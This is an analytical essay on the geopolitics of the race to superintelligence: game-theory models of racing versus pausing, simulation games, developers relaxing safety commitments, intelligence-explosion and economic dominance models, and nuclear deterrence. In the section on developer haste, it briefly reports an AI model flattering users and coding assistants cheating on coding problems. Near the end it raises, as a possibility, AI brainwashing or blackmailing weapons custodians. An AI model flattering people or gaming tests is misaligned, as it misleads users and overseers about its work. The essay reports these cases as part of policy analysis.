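If the cost is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. If the cost is 3, a country does better by doing the same as its rival. It gets 6 instead of 5 by holding back when the rival holds back, and 3 instead of 1 by accelerating when the rival accelerates.

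The model assumes that a single hasty country brings the whole cost c and that a second adds nothing to the danger, which strongly favours racing. Once a rival has accelerated, the danger no longer affects the other country's decision. If two hasty countries were riskier than one, holding back might make sense even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change, along with the assumption that both governments see the same risks.

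In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint can then be worthwhile if steady progress brings enough benefits in the meantime, but those benefits count for less the nearer AGI seems. In the simplest repeated version, if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round rises from 10% to 50%, the interim reward for restraint has to be nine times as large to stop a country from accelerating. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when governments think AGI is near, which is also when they are more likely to take it seriously.

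In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeated rounds make the competition worse. Root finds that a shared danger that accumulates could create the conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government that accepts the case for racing should also be afraid of winning. The case for the United States winning the race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but losing control of something that powerful would be a catastrophe. Superintelligence would probably also have to improve very quickly to outclass every rival, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. A rival might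 go to war to stop its development, and the few people in charge of it could end democracy at home.

They illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will. That threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the government would have to be more than 50% sure.

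Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the US government believes that its own project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, but that if it does nothing, there is a 20% chance of China building superintelligence, which the US considers just as bad. The US will go ahead unless a deal lowers the 20%, so their argument depends on such a deal being available.

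*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of disaster must be to turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes, which is worth 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability q of a disaster worth −D, and otherwise the builder gains W. Building it while the other side holds back is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

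The essay answers the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that stopping makes sense only if the risk is well above 50%. Ash reasoned that a state that stopped could not hit back if its rival secretly built a superintelligence that worked. The essay's formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, so this fear can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

Fear of losing still matters because it raises how much a side must trust its rival to stop before it should stop too. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20%, and a disaster would be 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should stop when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it has to be more than 62% sure. One commenter on the essay raised a different problem, which is that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning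 very highly.

In all of these authors' models, a mutual pause becomes more stable as the shared danger grows compared with the prize. They disagree about how large the danger is, which game theory can't settle. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions the more basic assumption that going fast is good for the side that does it. If it isn't, a selfish state should hold back even against a rival that races.

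### How bad would a disaster have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a place for all of these possibilities in one model. A front-runner and a laggard each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Four quantities describe their situation:

- the capability gap between them, Δ;
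- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which lets luck count for more and capability for less.

Depending on these, the two states are in one of four "worlds". In Preemption, both race. In Trust, they either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

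Suppose two equally capable states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. If only one races, its chance of coming first rises to 81.8%, according to the formula in the paper's appendix. If it does come first, its AI is safe 85% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 15%. Its overall chance of winning safely is therefore 0.818 × 0.85 = 0.695, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.818 × 0.15 = 0.123. With W = 1, racing is worth 0.695 − 0.123C, which is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6.

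If losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (C ≥ 1.6), a mutual pause is stable. Below that, both states race. A state will pause even if its rival races only when C reaches about 8.9. Between those two figures, whether a state pauses depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause too. For anyone who counts human extinction in C, 1.6 is a very low threshold. A government that imagines loss of control as an expensive accident might put C below 1.6.

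The laggard is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the front-runner has a capability lead of 0.2, so that it would come first 88% of the time if both paused. It would then pause if the laggard did, however small C is. But the laggard can raise its chance of coming first from 12% to 38% by racing, and it will race unless C is at least 3.6. If C is 3, two equal states could both pause, but here the front-runner pauses and the laggard doesn't.

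Part of this comes from the model's odd assumption that when both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, but safely. That is more like a careful race than a moratorium, and when W = 1 the loser gets nothing from it. A real moratorium would leave the laggard roughly where it is today, which might give it less reason to cheat.

The 15% figure is also less reliable than it looks. It comes partly from a survey in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI in general. They were not estimating how much danger racing adds. If racing carries only a 5% risk, two equal states can have a stable pause only if C is at least about 2.9, rather than 1.6.

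Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see the danger as greater. They cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government, among other evidence. But Arbel and Tokson point out that Trump rescinded the order as one of his first acts in office. Two of the seven authors on Roussel's paper are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, so they have a view on what the answer should be, though anyone can check the paper's arithmetic.

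### What people did in 43 simulated races

Game theorists work out what self-interested players ought to do, but people might be more or less cautious than that. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the race to advanced AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

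Four teams play the roles of the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, in which a team can invent and take up to two political actions and decides what its AI researchers will work on. It can keep the actions or the research secret. Towards the end, one or more teams can usually deploy an AI system at about the level of AGI, and a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

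In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy such a system the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Players running companies lectured governments about safety and then left their own safety research until the last moment. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, but usually at least one party with a lot of researchers secretly broke the agreement. Games tended to go better when players paused earlier, before anyone had reached AGI.

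The players knew more about AI risk than most people, which makes their refusal to wait more striking. At least 39 of the games included somebody who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. But nobody gets hurt in a game, and a team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit. The designers also set up the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted. When there was a treaty, the facilitator asked each party in private whether it would comply or cheat, which may have given some of them the idea of cheating.

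The findings are the impressions of three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. No comparison group played without a rival, so we can't tell how much of the recklessness came from competition. The games are decent evidence that people who understand the danger can still talk themselves into going ahead, but poor evidence of how often real executives would.

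### Signs of haste among developers

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) about whether speed is dangerous. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks competition is already making developers cut corners.

One of Brundage's examples is testing. Developers now typically give outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a model back for many months. If companies had simply become better at testing, he argues, they should be fixing more of the known or easily discovered faults before release. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming assistants cheated on coding problems.

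His other example is security. RAND researchers judged that the leading developers were years away from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers, yet they expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. If the developers are right about both their progress and their rivals, they are building systems they can't protect from theft.

All of this is consistent with competition eroding safety, but it doesn't prove it. Companies with no close rival also release faulty products, and good security is hard to achieve even without time pressure. The companies' own policies are more direct evidence. By 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did. This is sensible for each company, but it puts everyone at risk because one developer's lapse can lead the others to relax their safeguards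 too. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process as a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped and others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories, who include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

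Anthropic's reasoning isn't obviously wrong. OpenAI and Google are so close that a pause by one company might change little except which company leads. But OpenAI and Google could make the same argument, and if all three do, none of them will stop first. In a trust dilemma, the useful promise is to pause if the others do, with some way for each to check. Amodei's September call for an industry-wide slowdown was closer to such a promise, although rivals find it much easier to agree in public than to let a competitor check that they comply.

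### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that a close race is dangerous. He concludes that the United States should make sure the race isn't close.

His argument starts from the belief that a treaty wouldn't last. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he says that any government worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty would also see that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". Breaking the treaty would be easy, and each side would fear that the other was about to do it. Without a treaty, safety depends on whoever is ahead. A leader with a two-month margin can't stop for anything, but one with two years can use some of that time to work on alignment during the intelligence explosion, when it matters most. He concludes that the United States should build up its compute, protect its secrets from China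 and get well ahead.

This plan has the strong advantage of not requiring anybody to trust China. The formula from Armstrong and colleagues also supports the plan. At an enmity of 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the risk of disaster from 80% to 20%.

Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed in the same collection as Brundage's chapter. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when no government knows how far its rivals have got, and that quick and open progress would shorten it. Her argument is about avoiding war by miscalculation, and it is compatible with the finding that better-informed teams take more risks with safety. Openness might therefore make war less likely but AI less safe.

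The formula that supports Aschenbrenner's argument also gives a reason to doubt it, because the formula divides the lead by the enmity. If a country doubles its lead but makes its rival twice as hostile in the process, it can take no more safety precautions than before. Export controls and talk of dominance could plausibly provoke such hostility.

Speeding up to gain a lead can also use up time that safety researchers would otherwise have had. Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in 2032 and China in 2034, and the United States speeds up so that it could get there in 2029. If China does not react, the lead grows to five years, and the United States can wait until 2032 and still be first. If China speeds up by the same amount, the lead is still two years and everybody has lost three years of safety research. Speeding up to gain time for safety therefore depends on China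 reacting weakly. It may do so at the moment, since its leaders don't seem committed to superintelligence, but their lack of commitment also makes the race less urgent.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that China would let the United States build up a comfortable lead. China could shrink the lead by stealing the results, and if its spies couldn't steal them, it might use force. They argue that China would be likely to do neither only if it thought it had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. This argument is too simple, because China might also hold back if it didn't notice how far ahead the United States was, or if it was too afraid of war. The point about theft is stronger. In the simulated races, stealing AI models or research secrets was one of the most common moves, and it often surprised teams that had thought they were winning.

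A country's lead may also not give its companies time to spare. The United States could be two years ahead of China while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were two weeks apart. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of a single national project, which would solve this problem. Currently, someone would have to make the three competitors slow down together, which is easier within one country than between two because a government can pass a law.

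Finally, the leader has to be willing to pause and let its lead shrink. A government that has raced for years because it believes second place is intolerable will find it hard to stop just before the finish, especially if it isn't sure how far behind its rival is. None of the teams in the 43 games stopped at that point. Aschenbrenner's plan would be more convincing if the leader said in advance what evidence would make it wait, and gave somebody else the power to enforce that. Anthropic once made this kind of promise about its own models, but withdrew it when its competitors kept going.

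## Whether a lead would become lasting dominance

Aschenbrenner feared that a country a few months behind in the race to superintelligence might never catch up. Technological leads don't usually last. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one built with the help of spies. People who expect AI to be different think the leader could use its AI to get further ahead.

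Nick Bostrom's term for what the winner would gain is a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* he set the threshold at "complete world domination", so merely being the strongest would not count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat winning the race as gaining such an advantage. They point out that without it, the other countries could at least jointly resist the winner and might eventually catch up, so losing would be much less frightening.

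### How a lead could grow

The argument for an intelligence explosion begins with AI doing part of the work of AI researchers. This speeds up research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. The leader goes through this process first, so its AI becomes much better than anyone else's, and the leader uses that advantage to dominate its rivals before they can catch up.

Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how quickly it gets harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation makes research twice as fast. If each generation also needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 9 months, the one after that just under 7, and the one after that about 5. In theory, infinitely many generations would arrive within four years, though some resource would presumably run out first. If each generation instead needs three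 times as much research, progress slows down even though AI speeds up research just as much, and the next generation takes 18 months and the one after that 27.

Sceptics therefore concentrate on this step. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose critique Rendall and colleagues rank among the strongest, argues that good ideas become harder to find and that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the question is open. They say more data and compute may bring diminishing returns, but AI systems might also find more efficient ways to train their successors, and nobody knows how soon those gains would shrink.

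If research does accelerate, a lead of the same length can matter more. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND (Sytsma 2026), uses an estimate that better software currently doubles what developers can do with a given amount of compute about every six months. A rival six months behind can therefore do half as much as the leader with the same compute. Under the same estimate, automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast. At four times the current speed, the doubling would take about six weeks, and a rival six months behind could do only a sixteenth as much.

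If software progress eventually reaches a limit, a rival six months behind will reach it six months after the leader, and the gap will close. To make its dominance last, the leader must use those months to stop its rivals or to gain something they can't copy, such as a much larger economy.

### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

The best evidence on the first step is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About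 Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, although causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. The overall estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR calculates it, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

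Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which anyone would need to judge whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

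Before this assessment, someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace, but Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Even close observers had expected less, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that this would more than double each researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post was doubtful because using AI to write code had let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones only about as often as before.

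AI progress can also speed up for reasons that aren't self-reinforcing. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 were the cause. A new technique like reasoning can raise the pace for a while without making the next one easier to find.

Anthropic has its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thought the company had already crossed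 it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI has already doubled the company's pace, though the policy allows either.

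Cotra writes in her subtitle that, if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". METR's assessment makes this harder to dismiss, but a doubling so far doesn't show that the next will come more easily. Experts were already split on this. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect fully automated AI research and a rapid acceleration, while others see AI tools for researchers as a mundane extension of existing software.

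None of this shows that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its competitors, since OpenAI's newest model is about as capable as Anthropic's. If every leading developer speeds up at about the same time, AI could advance very quickly without any of them gaining a decisive lead.

### An economic route to dominance

Sytsma looks at a slower way for a lead to last. A country with better AI might use it more widely, learn from using it, earn more, and spend the money on more data centres. If this widens the gap faster than the follower can close it by copying and investing, the leader has what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage. Sytsma leaves open whether and how that wealth would turn into political or military dominance.

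The model follows the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology (T), in how widely they deploy AI (D) and in hardware (H). It measures each gap on a logarithmic scale, so 0 means that the two are equal. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, the first two gaps change like this:

dT/dt = rT + βD

dD/dt = ρT − sD

Here β is how much the leader learns from deploying AI more widely, and ρ is how much improving its technology helps it deploy more. The deployment gap tends to close at a rate s, as markets fill up and the follower imitates the leader. If r is negative, knowledge leaks to the follower and the technology gap tends to close. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in five years if nothing else affected it. If r is positive, better AI helps the leader make better AI faster than the follower can copy it.

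A positive r is the model's version of an intelligence explosion, and it always widens the gap. At r = 0.5, the gap doubles on the logarithmic scale every 1.4 years, even without any help from deployment. Each doubling squares the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's. If the leader's technology starts out twice as good, it becomes 4 times as good, then 16 times and then 256 times within about four years.

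The gap can widen even when r is negative, if βρ is larger than the product of the rates at which the two gaps close. Richardson's arms race ran away under the same kind of condition. Suppose both gaps close at a rate of 0.2, which gives a product of 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though its knowledge leaks just as fast.

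In the model, a shortage of chips slows deployment, but it can also protect whoever is able to buy most of them. A richer leader can buy more hardware, run more AI on it, learn more from that and become richer still. Let μ be the strength of the link from income to hardware, and suppose that the technology gap closes at a rate f and the hardware gap at a rate w. If investment responds quickly to profits, the leader pulls away when βμ is larger than f(w − μ). With f = 0.15, w = 0.2 and μ = 0.05, this happens if β is above 0.45.

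Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run gave the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months and then followed both economies, with the whole simulation lasting 20 years. When investment responds quickly, the results were as follows:

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
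|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

When investment responds slowly, the share reaching a 100-fold gap rises from 38.8% to 58.4%. A longer head start hardly affects whether the gap eventually closes, but it makes an extreme gap more likely within 20 years.

The leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to go from equal to 100 times larger in 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire economy. In the runs where the gap widens but stays below 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Many of the runs that count as a decisive advantage would therefore not seem very decisive to people living through them.

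### Why these figures are not probabilities

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. How often the runs had one depended on the range Sytsma chose for r, −0.30 to 0.50. If every value in that range is equally likely, r is positive five-eighths of the time. Sytsma doesn't claim a five-eighths chance of an intelligence explosion, and says the study isn't a forecast.

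The conclusion a reader should draw from the simulation depends mostly on what they already believed about an intelligence explosion. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive r, 78% reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative r. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that r is positive, but otherwise accepts the sampled ranges, should put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%, while someone who thinks there is a 90% chance should put it at about 70%.

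The upper limit of 0.5 depends on a guess about copying. Sytsma starts with software progress of 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, or a doubling every six months. If automated research quadruples this, it adds 4.2 a year. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters to the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up while the rest leaks to rivals. Multiplying 4.2 by 0.5 and 0.25 gives about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be 0.21, and r would be positive in 41% of draws instead of 62.5%.

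Some of the other assumptions also favour a lasting lead. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, although an appendix argues that a decisive advantage is still possible if this assumption is weakened. The model assumes that the follower doesn't catch up any faster when it is further behind. If it did, Sytsma says, some gaps that widen without limit in the model would settle at a very large but finite size. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that AI systems work reliably and stay under control.

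Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader by acting once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective policy, called full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced compute with measures to slow the leader's building of hardware. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of those with one. In the explosion cases where it failed, it delayed the gap by about 1.3 years on average. A policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, also at full strength, prevented the gap in 19% of the cases without an explosion and 1% of those with one.

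This result partly reflects how weak Sytsma made the policies, so it may overstate how hopeless the followers' position would be once an explosion begins. The strongest denial policy lowers r by only 0.06, for example from 0.3 to 0.24. Sabotage that stopped the leader's research would lower r much more. The 93% figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

The more useful finding is that strong denial worked in about a quarter of the explosion cases if the follower acted early, and that its success rate fell quickly as the follower waited. But early on, nobody can be sure that the lead will last, so a government could easily provoke its rival over an advantage that would have faded anyway. Denial may also be hard to carry out, because the follower has to restrict the supplies of a much richer country.

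### How leads leak away

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would be decisive. If AI progress were divided into numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Reaching AGI first would then matter little in itself. Dominance would depend mainly on how many levels the leader could climb in the time its rivals took to copy one.

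Copying is usually quicker than inventing, as DeepSeek showed with R1. A copier can also use distillation, training its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if each further improvement needs more data and compute than the last, the leader has to work harder to progress than its followers do. Anthropic too seems to think that knowledge leaks easily, because it redacted evidence that METR saw. It would have little reason to hide that evidence if other developers could do nothing with it.

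A rival can also steal the finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where a company at level five could keep out a determined and well-funded state. They think a company is very unlikely to reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. As long as security stays that weak, a state with good hackers need never fall very far behind in model quality.

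Theft works less well once AI does most of the research. A thief gets the model but not the data centres, so with a tenth of the leader's compute it can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, even if each is just as good. A stolen model also goes out of date. If software progress doubles the value of compute every six weeks, a model stolen three months ago is behind by a factor of four. The thief would have to keep stealing, and the leader has a strong reason to improve its security.

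Employees who leave also take knowledge with them, including what they learned from failed experiments that nobody publishes. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. People move more easily between companies in the same city than between rival countries, especially if the authorities discourage travel, as China's reportedly have. Automation would also gradually reduce this spread of knowledge, because a developer whose AI did the research would have fewer people who understood the results and could leave.

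The usual ways of catching up work well at roughly today's pace, when a rival can match a new method within months. They may stop working if research becomes several times faster, because a delay of the same length would then leave the rival much further behind. Anyone who expects AI leads to erode because earlier technological leads did is assuming that AI won't greatly speed up its own development.

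### From better AI to power

Even a country with a very large lead in AI would have to turn it into power that other countries cannot resist. The sceptics have a stronger case here, because much of that work is physical. Chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and data centres take 1.25 to 5.5 years, according to Sytsma. People also take time to adopt technology that already exists. Smartphones took about four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption, and they were easier to introduce than a new way of running a hospital or a steelworks.

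Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. A superintelligence might design an excellent drone very quickly, but a country would still have to manufacture it in large numbers, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

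The leader might avoid some of this delay by choosing methods that need little construction. It could break into its rivals' computer networks or make much better strategic decisions than they do. It might also invent a new kind of weapon that works in small numbers, perhaps one that undermines a rival's nuclear deterrent. Nobody can rule this out, because superintelligence would presumably think of things that people haven't. But it is the least certain part of the argument, and evidence about how fast Anthropic writes software doesn't help much in judging it.

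An intelligence explosion might put one developer far ahead for six months, which is too short a time to build many factories. Pulling ahead through economic growth would give the leader time to build them, but it would also give the follower years to copy, steal and hire. In Sytsma's model, even the runs with an intelligence explosion take about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap. A lead is most likely to last if the leader uses a brief superiority in AI to gain something slow to replace, such as control of the supply of advanced chips. It would have to recognise the opportunity and act quickly, while its rivals failed to react.

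Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a rival country facing permanent subordination would consider sabotaging the leader's data centres or striking them with missiles. They think either could stop the work there almost at once.

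## Whether rivals would attack first

A country that bombs a rival's data centres because of what they might produce in two years is making a preventive attack. It fights now because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack strikes first at an enemy who is about to attack, and international law is more likely to allow it. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI for good.

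### When an early strike would make sense

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability q that its rival will come to dominate it, and that an attack now would remove a fraction s of that danger. Let L be the harm of being dominated, and C the cost of the attack, including whatever the rival does in return. Attacking makes sense only if

q × s × L > C.

If an attack would halve the danger, it is justified only when domination would be more than ten times as bad as the attack's consequences if q is 20%, or a little over three times as bad if q is 60%. Against a rival that would respond with nuclear weapons, the consequences could be at least as bad as domination, and then no value of q would justify attacking. Attacks too small or too well hidden to provoke nuclear retaliation are more tempting.

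*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies three doubts that might keep q low. A Chinese leader may not be sure that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to threaten China's survival. If the leader thought each of these claims had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, q would be 12.5%. The leader might also expect China to catch up eventually, which would make waiting less frightening.

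The country in front might attack too. Lawfare suggests that a state with AGI could be tempted into a war of conquest before its rivals got it. And the country behind might prefer not to attack. Mueller thinks China could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal what they learned and put it to better use. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to steal.

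### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons do a lot to keep C high. According to an 80,000 Hours interview, deterrence works by persuading an adversary that acting would bring it too much harm or probably fail. This depends mainly on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to survive a surprise attack and still hit back. Countries protect this ability by hiding missiles in submarines and moving them around on trucks.

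Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI might threaten a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. AI might find submarines and mobile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them, or make a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived. It might also help hackers get into the command systems leaders use to order a launch.

James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks none of this would be reliable enough to act on. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried warheads almost simultaneously, which would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work as planned. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions. An AI could simulate it, but the simulation would depend on many assumptions, and the attacker would have no good way to tell whether the estimated chance of success was right.

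Suppose there are 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. Even at 99.9% each, at least one launcher survives 10% of the time.

The defender can also keep making the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, choose hiding places at random and cut its command computers off from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the forces that hunt them. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb that came by another route. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences, and a desperate government could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia.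 Cyberattacks on command systems would probably do only temporary damage, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons themselves.

Fearon therefore expects even a huge lead in AI to give a country little power over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In his view, nuclear weapons let a weaker major power win a conflict with a stronger one if it is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war. He has no answer to the possibility that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he doubts it could.

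Many of these countermeasures take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because weapons improved slowly. If the United States had acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, both sides would have been tempted to strike first. An intelligence explosion might produce designs for a similar jump, but the attacker would still need time to build the sensors and interceptors. Fearon's case is stronger for a country with a large, well-hidden arsenal than for one that would have to build its decoys quickly.

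### Why fear could be enough

A Chinese leader who wrongly believes that an American model is about to make China's missiles useless has the same reason to attack as one who is right. Mueller therefore thinks that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist at RAND, similarly warned in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that new AI capabilities might make people think they would lose if they hesitated.

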